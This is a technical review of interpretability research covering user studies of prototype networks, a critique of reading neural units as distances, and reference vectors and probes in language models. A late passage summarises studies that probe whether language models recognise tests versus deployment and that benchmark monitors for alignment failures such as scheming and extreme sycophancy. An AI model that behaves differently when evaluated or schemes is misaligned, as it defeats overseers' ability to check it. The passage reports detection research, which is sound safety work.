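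With ProtoTree, participants accepted correct and wrong predictions at almost the same rate. They understood decision trees, since they correctly answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple example. Their difficulty seems to have been judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. The published p-values are consistent with about ten data points. With so few, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant, so the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence either way. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a ProtoTree explanation from the HIVE study in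 which patches that may look quite different to a person have scores of 0.960 to 0.993. They regard the gap between the model's similarity scores and the similarity people see as unresolved.

Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 per cent more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 per cent more accurate for high-risk ones. Their confidence in their own understanding fell slightly after they learned how well they had done. We can't tell from these results how an ornithologist would have done, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are far from real uses.

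### Clear prototypes and poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise several features of HIVE. It covered only two prototype models and one dataset, and its participants gave fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently. Its rectangles could cover more than the area that matched. It also left out the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, although the model compares all of them at once.

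Their own study covered six part-prototype models and ACE, a method that groups image segments into concepts but does not classify images. They used images of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats and dogs from ImageNet, and they outlined the area of strongest activation instead of drawing a rectangle. The participants were Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test.

Workers first saw prototypes in pairs and chose one, both or neither, depending on which highlighted a relevant, identifying part of the subject. They then did the same with matches, each showing a prototype and the region of a new image that the model had matched to it. In a final task, they saw a model's ten highest-scoring prototypes for an image, along with their relative scores, and guessed which class the model had chosen. Classes were labeled with numbers instead of names.

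| Method | Prototypes accepted (%) | Matches accepted (%) | Model's class guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Workers approved of nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches, and the other models did worse. All the matches involved prototypes that were important to the decision, so weak matches with little effect on the result cannot explain the low figures. However, Davoodi and colleagues did not report a score for pairs of patches that people had chosen as alike, so it is unclear how close a perfect model would come to 100 per cent.

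The final task tested a different skill from HIVE, so its high scores do not contradict HIVE's results. A worker could guess the model's class by noticing which number appeared most often near the top of the list, without looking at the patches. The result shows that people can follow how the scores add up, but it covers only images for which the ten displayed prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. With ProtoPool, this was true of only 12 per cent of decisions on birds, and using 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the figure to 39 per cent.

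Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to the fact that a classifier only needs the correct class's prototype to be closer than the others, not close in absolute terms. If the closest patch in a photograph of a sparrow is at a squared distance of 5 from a sparrow prototype and 9 from a wren prototype, the network classifies the photograph correctly, although neither prototype is a good match. In one test, TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the cats and dogs with only seven prototypes, one for each class, and the matched regions bore very little resemblance to the prototypes.

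In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that training with class labels can make this worse. They tested ProtoQuant, the codebook method described earlier, on PartImageNet, photographs in which people have outlined parts such as heads and wheels. They described each part by the prototypes found inside it and then found the most similar region in the other photographs. With an unchanged DINOv2 backbone, that region showed the same part 79.2 per cent of the time. After they trained the backbone to recognise the classes, the figure fell to 30.7 per cent, while the accuracy of a linear classifier on the prototype scores rose from 85.2 to 89.1 per cent.

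### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Pardyl and colleagues propose DisParQ, a method that learns prototypes without class labels and does not change the backbone. It describes each image with at most 16 of its 1,024 prototypes and assigns every location in the image to exactly one prototype. They compared it with PIP-Net and with CFM, which learns a dictionary of visual concepts and names them with words.

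Each of 120 participants answered 42 questions. In half of them, participants saw patches that strongly activated one prototype and rated how consistent the patches were on a scale of 1 to 5. In the other half, they saw the same kind of patches beside a new photograph with four marked regions and had to pick the region that the model had matched to the prototype. This task directly tests whether people see the likeness that the network reports, on ordinary photographs with no added noise. Guessing would score at most 25 per cent.

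| Method | All images (%) | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | PartImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

People did far better than chance with all three methods, which is the best evidence so far that the likeness is often visible. Even with the best method, participants picked the wrong region about 30% of the time. That method's developers ran the study, though they hid which method had produced each prototype.

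Participants rated DisParQ's prototypes the most consistent overall. On PartImageNet they gave all three methods similarly low ratings, yet their success rate at finding the right region was 16 points higher with DisParQ than with PIP-Net. Ratings also failed to match performance in the early experiment with recipes.

DisParQ uses a small transformer to read all the prototypes in an image together, so the class score is no longer a sum of matches, as it was in earlier models. Removing a prototype and recomputing the score gives an estimate of how much it contributed. People may find such a model easier to read, but an auditor cannot check the score with simple arithmetic.

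*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study in which two groups of 25 people watched an agent drive in a car-racing game. Prototype explanations helped them anticipate when the agent would fail, but did not increase their reported confidence. In HIVE, explanations made people trust predictions but did little to help them find errors. Both results can be right, since predicting failures in a driving game is a very different task from naming birds.

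*ProDG* (2026), which presents a method for generating pictures of prototypes, compares its explanations with a random control. Participants chose which of two explanations better fitted an image. One used the classes the model had activated most strongly, and the other used classes picked at random. The paper reports that its explanations kept some useful information, though it describes the task as difficult.

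### Correction by users and clinical uses

A prototype that looks wrong to a person can still be useful if the person can then fix the model. ProtoPDebug (Bontempelli and colleagues, 2023) lets people correct prototype networks through feedback. Earlier tools required users to mark irrelevant pixels. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) point out that judging a prototype from its matches in a few images takes less work, and that the judgement carries over to other images. For example, a user who rejects a prototype that responds to a watermark doesn't have to mark the watermark in every photograph.

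Removing a prototype that mixes something useful with something else discards the useful part too. Michalski and colleagues therefore let users split a PIP-Net prototype in two. One prototype in their paper responds to both throats and heads, in different colours. The user sorts some of its patches into two groups, and the method copies the channel that serves as the prototype, along with its class weights. It then trains only the two channels, one for each group.

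The loss is −log(a) for a patch in the first group and −log(b) for a patch in the second, where a and b are the shares of the original channel and its copy at that position. If the original channel had a share of 0.9 before copying, the two channels start with about 0.47 each, and the loss is 0.75. If training raises the correct channel to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Because the shares add up to 1, the other channel then has at most 0.1. Another loss term keeps both channels low on patches that belong to neither group.

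The method looks for prototypes whose patches form separate clusters in latent space, so users don't have to inspect hundreds of channels. In a study with images of birds, cars and pets, users checked whether a prototype was inconsistent, sorted its patches, and judged the two prototypes created by splitting it. Michalski and colleagues report that splitting made the prototypes more consistent without reducing accuracy. The rest of the backbone does not change, so a split can work only if the backbone's features already distinguish the two groups of patches.

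According to Baniecki and Biecek, researchers have applied prototype networks to tissue samples, skin lesions, X-rays and three-dimensional brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, partly so that people can correct the models. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* cites Carlone and colleagues' model for identifying breast cancer as an example of users accepting visual explanations.

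Clinicians will not use a tool they reject, but their acceptance is weak evidence that its explanations are right, since HIVE's participants also accepted most of the wrong predictions. It would be more informative to measure whether doctors catch more of a model's errors when they see its prototypes. Such a test should include scans from several hospitals, in case the model has learned to recognise the scanner.

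### Automatic measures and human judgement

Studies with people take time and money, so researchers often use automatic measures instead. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* provides code for 22 such measures, 13 of them new. One of its datasets shows animals against different backgrounds in the training and test photographs, so researchers can check whether prototypes stay on the animal when the background changes.

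Purity, a common measure for bird images, is the share of a prototype's most strongly activating patches that show its most frequent body part. A prototype that responds to both red and yellow throats would have perfect purity, although a user might well call it inconsistent. Michalski and colleagues chose a backbone for PIP-Net partly because its purity was high, at 0.92, and still found prototypes they wanted to split. Pardyl and colleagues report a purity of only 0.47 for PIP-Net with a different backbone and a somewhat different procedure, so purity figures are comparable only within one study.

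Other measures estimate how alike two pictures look. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) calls human judgement the ideal test but infeasible at scale, so it uses two measures of perceptual similarity, LPIPS and DISTS, instead. By these measures, its prototypes resembled the input 17 per cent more closely on average than those of the best competing model. A good score means the pictures look alike, but the network may have matched them for another reason. In the compression experiment, for example, a compressed bird's head and a prototype of the same head would look very similar, even though the network relied partly on the compression marks.

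Kim and colleagues compared automatic measures with people's answers, but only for GradCAM's heat maps. The measures tested whether a heat map was in the right place, and they barely correlated with participants' confidence in the prediction.

In the DisParQ study, Pardyl and colleagues report both automatic measures and human results for the same three prototype methods, so the two can be roughly compared. For PIP-Net, they report each automatic measure twice, before and after training with class labels.

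| Images | Measure | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | People find the right region (%) | 65.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Birds | Purity (%) | 54.5 | 37.3 / 47.0 | 16.1 |
| PartImageNet | People find the right region (%) | 69.3 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| PartImageNet | Purity on the object (%) | 81.5 | 68.5 / 59.3 | 54.7 |
| PartImageNet | Same part in every image (%) | 16.3 | 10.2 / 6.4 | 12.4 |

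Both purity measures rank the three methods in the same order as people's performance with them. This is weak support for purity, because a random ranking would match the human one a sixth of the time. The size of the purity gaps is also misleading, because on birds DisParQ's purity was at least 7 points higher than PIP-Net's, but participants found the right region about equally often with both. The measure of whether a prototype marks the same part in every image ranks CFM ahead of PIP-Net, although people did slightly better with PIP-Net.

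## Reading the units of an ordinary network as distances

ProtoPNet and its successors include a layer designed to compute distances. Most neural networks have no such layer, but Oursland, an independent researcher, proposes reading their ordinary units as measures of distance too, so that a small activation means the input closely matches a learned reference. Researchers usually find out what a unit detects by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. Under Oursland's proposal, those would be the inputs that match its reference worst.

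### The derivation for one unit

A unit multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Oursland's derivation uses the absolute value instead, so the unit's output is |Wx + b|, where W is the row of weights.

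Mahalanobis distance, which measures gaps in units of the data's own spread, has one gap for each principal component. Take a single component with direction v (a vector of length 1), and let λ be the variance of the data along v and μ their mean. The gap between x and the mean is

|v · (x − μ)| / √λ = |(v/√λ) · x − (v · μ)/√λ|

which is the output of a unit with weights W = v/√λ and bias b = −(v · μ)/√λ.

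Suppose v = (1, 0), λ = 4 and μ = (3, 0). The unit then has W = (0.5, 0) and b = −1.5. For the point (7, 5) it outputs |3.5 − 1.5| = 2, so the point is two standard deviations from the mean. For the point (3, 100) it outputs |1.5 − 1.5| = 0, a perfect match, even though the point is 100 away from the mean. The second coordinate has zero weight, so every point on the vertical line through (3, 0) is at distance zero. With more coordinates, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space.

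An analyst who has only the weights and bias can work out v = (1, 0) from the direction of W and λ = 4 from its length. From the bias, the analyst learns only that v · μ = 3, which is true of every point on the line μ₁ = 3, including (3, 0) and (3, 100). The unit therefore defines a hyperplane, and the analyst cannot recover a prototype from it.

The same algebra works for any weights. A unit with W = (3, 4) and b = −10 becomes a distance along v = (0.6, 0.8) with a "variance" of 0.04, even if it has never processed any data. So the derivation shows that a unit could measure a Mahalanobis distance, but not that training produces units that do. A unit measures one only if v is a principal component of some group of inputs and Wx + b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over that group.

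Several units together can identify a point. A second unit with v = (0, 1), λ = 25 and the same mean outputs 20 for the point (3, 100), and both units are zero only at (3, 0). *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025) shows that a block with as many units as the input has dimensions gives the reference point as μ = −W⁻¹b, if the weight matrix W is invertible. An ordinary layer rarely meets this condition. A layer of 128 units reading the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit sets 128 conditions on 784 unknowns, so even if some image puts every unit at zero, so does every other point in a space of at least 656 dimensions. The next layer would also have to add up the squares of the outputs to get the full distance, but it computes a weighted sum of the outputs themselves.

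ReLU makes the reference even larger. A single ReLU unit with the weights from the example outputs zero for every point whose first coordinate is 3 or less, so under the distance reading all of these points match perfectly, including (−1000, 5). Two ReLU units with opposite weights and biases can replace one absolute value unit, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), but ordinary training does not force units to form such pairs.

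### Perturbing a trained network

Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, tested which reading fits trained networks by altering the hidden units of small classifiers after training them on MNIST. Each network had one hidden layer, with either ReLU or absolute-value activations, and an output layer with one score per digit. He trained each kind 20 times and measured accuracy on the training images to see how the alterations affected the features learned from them.

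He altered the value Wx + b, before the activation function, in three ways. Scaling multiplied every unit's value by the same number. Shifting added a percentage of the unit's range and shrank the values slightly so that the largest stayed the same. Capping replaced every value above a limit with the limit. He expected shifting to disrupt distances, since it moves the zero point, and scaling and capping to disrupt intensities.

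| Alteration | Accuracy with ReLU (%) | Accuracy with absolute value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| Scaled to 1,000% | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| Scaled to 10% | 98.10 | 99.98 |
| Scaled to 1% | 75.33 | 94.76 |
| Shifted by −3% | 98.13 | 97.86 |
| Shifted by −1% | 98.31 | 99.82 |
| Shifted by +1% | 98.26 | 99.81 |
| Shifted by +2% | 98.14 | 98.85 |
| Shifted by +10% | 96.31 | 81.40 |
| Shifted by +25% | 81.60 | 23.43 |
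| Capped at 50% of maximum | 98.14 | 99.60 |
| Capped at 20% of maximum | 93.84 | 88.55 |

Oursland reports that accuracy was stable when the values were scaled to between 10 and 200 per cent, but was much more sensitive to shifts. The ReLU networks kept roughly their original accuracy for shifts between −3 and +2 per cent, while the accuracy of the absolute value networks fell below 99 per cent for shifts beyond ±1 per cent. He concludes that the networks rely mainly on distances.

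The conclusion does not follow, because a network that encodes intensities would behave the same way. For example, a network can be built by hand so that a large activation means a strong feature. One such network has three hidden units, each with a maximum output of 10. The score of class A is the activation of unit 1, and the score of class B is the sum of units 2 and 3 plus a bias of 0.05. For one image, the three activations are 10, 5 and 4.

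| Alteration | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.05 | A |
| Scaled to 1,000% | 100 | 90.05 | A |
| Scaled to 10% | 1 | 0.95 | A |
| Scaled to 1% | 0.1 | 0.14 | B |
| Shifted by +10%, largest value fixed | 10 | 10.15 | B |

Scaling every hidden activation by the same factor scales every output score by that factor, apart from the bias. The highest score therefore stays highest until the activations become so small that the bias determines the result. This is true whatever the units encode. Oursland suggests that the softmax step in the training loss might explain why accuracy stays stable, but softmax never changes which score is highest. He also finds the drop in accuracy at very small scales hard to explain, but the bias accounts for it. Without a bias in the output layer, accuracy would not change at any scale.

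A shift, by contrast, adds a different amount to each class's score, depending on the weights, so it can change the order. The absolute value networks are more sensitive because a small shift changes the output of almost every unit, whereas a ReLU unit with a strongly negative value outputs zero both before and after the shift.

The capping result is harder to reconcile with Oursland's summary. A cap at 20 per cent of the maximum changes only large values, and it lowered the accuracy of the absolute value networks by more than 11 points, so the networks use information in large activations. A network of distance units could also use large activations, because it helps to know that an input is far from a reference, so this result is no better for distinguishing the two readings.

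The statistical tests add little. Oursland writes that the small changes within the stable ranges were not significant, but for ReLU networks scaled to 10 per cent he lists a p-value of about 3 in a billion. He also lists p-values far below 0.05 for the unaltered network, where there should be no difference to detect.

Oursland acknowledges that "we cannot definitively disprove intensity-based interpretations", because intensity features have no agreed definition. He doubts that such features exist, and compares searching for them to looking for the Loch Ness Monster. He argues that a unit which seems to detect one digit may really measure distance from all the others. But if every intensity can be redescribed in this way, no measurement of a network's outputs could count against the distance reading.

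In an open peer review, *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"*, Valle (2025) asks for a clearer definition of a distance metric and of how it relates to shifting, scaling and capping. He also finds that the paper's equation implies 784 hidden units while the published code has 128, and that the scaling formula is ambiguous. He doubts that results from a network with one hidden layer carry over to modern deep networks. Valle does not report rerunning the experiment, and the follow-up studies are Oursland's own. An independent replication would take little compute because the networks are tiny.

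A more informative experiment would measure where the units' hyperplanes lie relative to the clusters. If a unit measures distance from a cluster, its hyperplane should pass through the middle of that cluster, whereas a unit that separates two clusters should have its hyperplane between them. With ten digits and 128 units, many hyperplanes would pass close to the middle of some cluster by chance, so the researcher would also need to count how often random hyperplanes do so.

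### Forcing the output to be a distance

Oursland later built the two readings into the output layer to see which one networks learn more easily (*Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, 2025). The standard training loss rewards a high score for the correct digit. He added a second activation function after the output layer so that its values could not be negative. In the ReLU2 and Abs2 designs, the correct digit must have the largest value, like an intensity. ReLU2-Neg and Abs2-Neg reverse the sign at the end, so the correct digit must have the smallest value before the reversal, like a distance.

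Each network had 128 hidden units, and Oursland trained each design 20 times. His tables give the same accuracies for 5,000 and 50,000 passes through the training data, but his discussion gives lower ones. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, though the pattern is the same in the tables and the discussion.

| Design | Value the correct digit needs | Test accuracy in tables (%) | Test accuracy in discussion (%) |
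|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU2 | largest | 56.31 | 47.20 |
| ReLU2-Neg | smallest | 96.46 | 94.93 |
| Abs2 | largest | 95.95 | 95.35 |
| Abs2-Neg | smallest | 92.25 | 90.08 |

With ReLU, the distance version, which has a reversed sign, did far better than its counterpart, but with the absolute value it did worse. If networks naturally preferred distances, it should have done better in both cases. Oursland accepts that this complicates his hypothesis and that networks can adopt either representation.

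He traces the failure of ReLU2 to dead units. Each output unit represents the wrong digit for about 90 per cent of the images, so training mostly pushes its value down. Once the value is below zero, ReLU outputs zero and passes back no correction, so the unit can stop learning. A third of ReLU2's output units did not respond to any image. Reversing the sign avoids this, because training then pushes the values for wrong digits up. The difference shows that ReLU is a poor last step for a classifier that needs high scores, whether or not its units measure distances.

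Oursland treats points on a unit's hyperplane as the unit's prototypes. He notes that these prototypes need not match what people see as similar, and that recovering them becomes computationally intractable in high dimensions. Infinitely many sets of points define the same hyperplane, so more computing power would not solve this.

His OffsetL2 layer avoids the problem by storing an explicit reference point for each digit. For a hidden activation h, the value for digit i is

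yᵢ = √(Σₖ αᵢₖ² (hₖ − μᵢₖ)²)

where training learns both the reference point μᵢ and the weights αᵢ, much as some forms of learning vector quantization learn their distance measure. The best version reached 97.61 per cent, compared with 96.62 for the ordinary ReLU network. Both are well below the accuracy of Li and colleagues' earlier prototype network on the same digits.

OffsetL2 worked equally well with the sign reversed (97.56 per cent) and without the reversal (97.61 per cent). Without it, the network chooses the digit whose reference point is farthest from the image. Anyone who explained its decisions by the nearest reference point would name the digit the network scores lowest. So even when a network is known to compute distances to learned points, an auditor has to check whether closeness counts for a class or against it.

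### Gradient descent as clustering

In *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM* (December 2025, revised July 2026), Oursland turns from what units represent to how they learn. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard method of fitting clusters to data. It first calculates each cluster's responsibility for each data point, which is the probability that the point came from that cluster. It then adjusts each cluster to fit the points, weighting each point by the cluster's responsibility for it, and repeats both steps.

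Suppose a network computes distances d₁, d₂ and so on from an input to several references, and training maximises

L = log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

This quantity is large when at least one reference is close. The theorem states that its derivative with respect to dⱼ is −rⱼ, where

rⱼ = exp(−dⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ)

is the responsibility of reference j. The proof takes one line of calculus: the derivative of a logarithm of a sum is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum. For distances of 1, 2 and 3, the responsibilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so training pulls hardest on the nearest reference. Ordinary gradient descent thus weights its corrections as EM would, without a separate step to calculate the responsibilities.

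Classifiers trained with cross-entropy follow a similar rule if each class's distance is its score with the sign reversed. If the second class is correct, the derivative of the loss with respect to its distance is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, so training reduces that distance. The derivatives for the other two classes are −0.67 and −0.09, so training increases their distances, more strongly for the nearer class.

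Oursland states that the result is a special case of Fisher's identity, long known in statistics, and that it holds for any numbers dⱼ, whether or not they are distances. The result is therefore not evidence for the distance reading. He presents no experiments and limits the claim to how training changes a network, excluding what a trained network computes when it processes a prompt.

The identity also does not hold in the same form for attention, the mechanism language models use to weight earlier words, because its softmax is inside the network rather than in the loss. During training, a word's attention score rises if attending to it reduces the error more than the current weighted average does, so the change in score depends on the word's usefulness rather than its distance.

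The formula also helps explain the poor matches that Davoodi and colleagues found in prototype networks. Adding 50 to all three distances leaves the responsibilities unchanged at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier would be just as confident.

### A sparse autoencoder without a decoder

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) uses the theory to design a network. A standard sparse autoencoder learns partly by reconstructing its input with a second component, the decoder. Oursland's version has only a layer of 64 ReLU units, whose outputs he treated as distances. He trained the layer on MNIST without labels to maximise L, so that at least one output would be close to zero for each image.

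On its own, this objective has a trivial solution in which every unit outputs zero for every image. Statistical cluster models avoid the equivalent problem with a term that controls each cluster's volume. Oursland replaced that term with two penalties, one on units whose output hardly varies and one on units whose outputs are correlated. He then trained each combination three times to test which parts were necessary.

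| Training terms | Units with nearly constant output | Redundancy between units | Entropy of responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| L only | 64 of 64 | not given | 4.16 |
| L and variance penalty | 0 | 1,875 | 3.77 |
| L and both penalties | 0 | 29 | 3.85 |
| Both penalties without L | 0 | 28 | 1.99 |

Training with L alone led to collapse, as the theory predicted. The two penalties prevented this as intended, but they did so equally well without L, the term that makes training resemble EM. Oursland did not measure how useful the features were without L, so the experiment does not show how much L contributes to their quality.

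The entropies measure how widely the units share responsibility for an image. An even split among n units has an entropy of log n, so 3.85 corresponds to about 47 units and 1.99 to about 7. The figure of 47 agrees with another of Oursland's measurements. On average, 17.2 of the 64 units had an output above zero for a given image, which leaves about 47 at exactly zero. Oursland calls the representation sparse because few units are active, but under his convention zero means a match. A typical image therefore matches about 47 of the 64 references perfectly, and listing those 47 explains the image hardly better than listing all 64.

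To assess the features, Oursland trained a linear classifier to recognise digits from the 64 outputs. It was 93.4 per cent accurate, compared with 90.3 per cent for a standard sparse autoencoder of the same width. He notes that the same kind of classifier scores about 92 per cent on the raw pixels, so the standard autoencoder was a weak baseline. He had not tuned the settings of either model. The new model's mean squared reconstruction error was more than five times higher, although it had no trained decoder, so he used its transposed weights instead.

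When he displayed the units' weights as pictures, many looked like digits, and he takes this as a sign that the units had learned prototypes. But each picture shows the direction W, while the reference in his theory is the region where the output is zero. If the digit-shaped part of a picture has positive weights, an image of that digit raises the unit's output, which means a worse match under the distance reading. The pictures are easier to understand under the usual intensity reading, in which a large output means that the unit has detected the pattern.

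Oursland acknowledges that he has not tested the method on deeper networks, larger datasets or the activations of language models.

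## Reference vectors and linear probes in trained models

An analyst can supply the reference point that an ordinary unit's weights do not identify. The analyst runs inputs of one kind, such as harmful requests, through the trained network, records their activations at one layer, and compares each new input's activation with the recorded ones. This method requires no retraining, works on large language models, and is closely related to training a linear probe on the same activations.

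### Stored examples, averages and distances

The most direct approach stores every recorded activation and looks up the closest ones. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) does this at each layer of a network. It presents the nearest training examples as an explanation and also uses them to estimate how well the training data support a prediction. The method is a hybrid classifier that uses these neighbours when it predicts, so the neighbours explain its own predictions better than the original network's output.

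Averages take less memory to store than the individual activations. Subtracting the average activation for one group of inputs from the average for another gives a direction, and a new activation's score is its dot product with that direction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used this method to look for signs that a language model distinguishes tests from real use, subtracting the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts. Doing this for six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers gave 480 directions.

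A direction computed at one layer may be useless at another. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed such directions for 17 concepts in 29 language models. He compared the direction at the start and end of each stretch of layers where the two groups separate most clearly. The average cosine similarity was only 0.285, where 1 would mean the direction had not changed.

Detecting unusual inputs requires only one group of normal examples. *LPDS* (2026) tests language models on variations of the same problem and computes an activation's squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean activation on the variations that the model answered correctly. A large distance means that the activation is unlike those from correct answers.

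*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the change in activation from one layer to the next. It uses only the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, which avoids estimating the full covariance matrix. For a 4,096-dimensional activation, that matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to coordinates that barely vary on normal inputs, where the paper reports the clearest signs of misbehaviour.

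Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether such scores catch unanticipated failures. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including scheming and extreme sycophancy. At a low false-alarm rate, a guard model caught 39 per cent of these failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis score and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, raised this to 45 per cent. Because a large distance shows only that an input is unlike the reference data, not that it is unsafe, the test data also included harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

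In robotics, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) recommends Mahalanobis distance as a default for detecting failed tasks, because it performed about as well as a separately trained detector on most tasks. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance detected every unusual case and outperformed Euclidean distance, but tended to overfit its calibration examples.

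### From the nearest average to a linear classifier

Choosing the class with the nearest average is a form of linear classification. If z is the activation and μ is the average of a class, the squared Euclidean distance between them is

‖z − μ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 μ·z + ‖μ‖²

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which average is nearest. Without it, finding the smallest distance is the same as finding the largest value of

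μ·z − ‖μ‖²/2

This is a linear classifier with weights μ and bias −‖μ‖²/2. With two classes, the rule chooses class 1 if

(μ₁ − μ₀)·z > (‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²)/2

The weights are the difference of the means, and the boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two means. In the earlier example with references A = (1, 1) and B = (3, 3), the activation (6, 1) scores 7 − 1 = 6 for A and 21 − 9 = 12 for B, so B is nearer. Cosine similarity also gives a linear rule, with weights μ/‖μ‖ and no bias.

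Mahalanobis distance gives a linear rule if all classes share one covariance matrix S. The term zᵀS⁻¹z is then the same for every class, which leaves

μᵀS⁻¹z − μᵀS⁻¹μ/2

For equally common classes, this is linear discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher published in 1936. With two classes, its weights are S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). In the same example, the difference between B and A is (2, 2), and multiplying by S⁻¹ turns it into (0.08, 8). The second coordinate then has a hundred times the weight of the first, so A becomes the nearer reference.

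If each class has its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms no longer cancel and the boundary is curved. The raw distance can then be misleading. Suppose two classes both average 0 on a single coordinate z, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Every value other than 0 is fewer standard deviations from the second class's mean, so the nearest-class rule would choose that class for all of them. Quadratic discriminant analysis corrects this by adding the logarithm of the covariance matrix's determinant to the squared distance. At z = 0.5, the totals are 0.25 for the first class and 4.61 for the second, so the corrected rule chooses the first. At z = 5, they are 25 and 4.86, so it chooses the second. No linear rule could separate these classes in this way, because their averages are the same.

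Nearest-neighbour rules are not linear either. Their boundary bends around the stored examples, and a class can occupy several separate regions.

Any linear probe can also be rewritten as a choice between two references. If the probe chooses class 1 when w·z + b is positive, and m is any point on its boundary, then it makes the same decisions as a rule that picks the nearer of m + w and m − w. Since m can be any boundary point, infinitely many pairs of references describe the same probe, and none of them has to resemble a real activation. An analyst who presented one pair as the probe's prototypes would be adding information that the probe does not contain.

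### How each example affects the weights

A difference of means and a linear probe are therefore the same kind of classifier with different weights. In a difference of means, all examples in a class count equally, so each of 72 positive examples supplies 1/72 of the positive average. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to minimise the total cross-entropy on the training examples, typically with a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. At the solution,

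w = (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ

where yᵢ is the label of example i, either 1 or 0, and pᵢ is the probability of label 1 that the probe assigns to it.

The probe's weights are thus also a weighted sum of training activations, but the examples with the largest prediction errors have the largest coefficients. A positive example with a predicted probability of 0.99 has a coefficient of 0.01/λ, while one with 0.40 has 0.60/λ, sixty times as large. A mislabeled example can therefore have a large influence on a probe, whereas in an average it has the same weight as every other example.

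The way a reference vector or probe is built affects how easily an outsider can trace a decision to named examples. A nearest neighbour is one identifiable case. An average weights a known list of cases equally, and anyone can remove a case and recompute it with simple arithmetic. An auditor could also list a logistic probe's coefficient for each example, but each coefficient depends on all the other examples, so removing one means retraining the probe.

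### Comparisons on language models

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the activations of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They also tested steering, adding a direction to the model's activations so that its answers include the concept. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2.

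| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference of means and the probe detected concepts equally well, and both far outperformed sparse autoencoders. But a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, so much of the task did not require activations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive passages, while the ordinary negative ones came from Gemma-2, so a detector could also partly learn to recognise the writer. The test set reduced this risk with harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense.

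The difference of means did worse than other linear probes on a subtler task, distinguishing factual from hallucinated answers. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained detectors on activations from three language models of about 7 billion parameters, using three datasets of between 4,135 and 20,000 examples. The difference of means reached an average AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.920 for linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage, which stabilises the covariance estimate by pulling it towards a simpler matrix. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached 0.952, and a small neural network on the same activations did no better.

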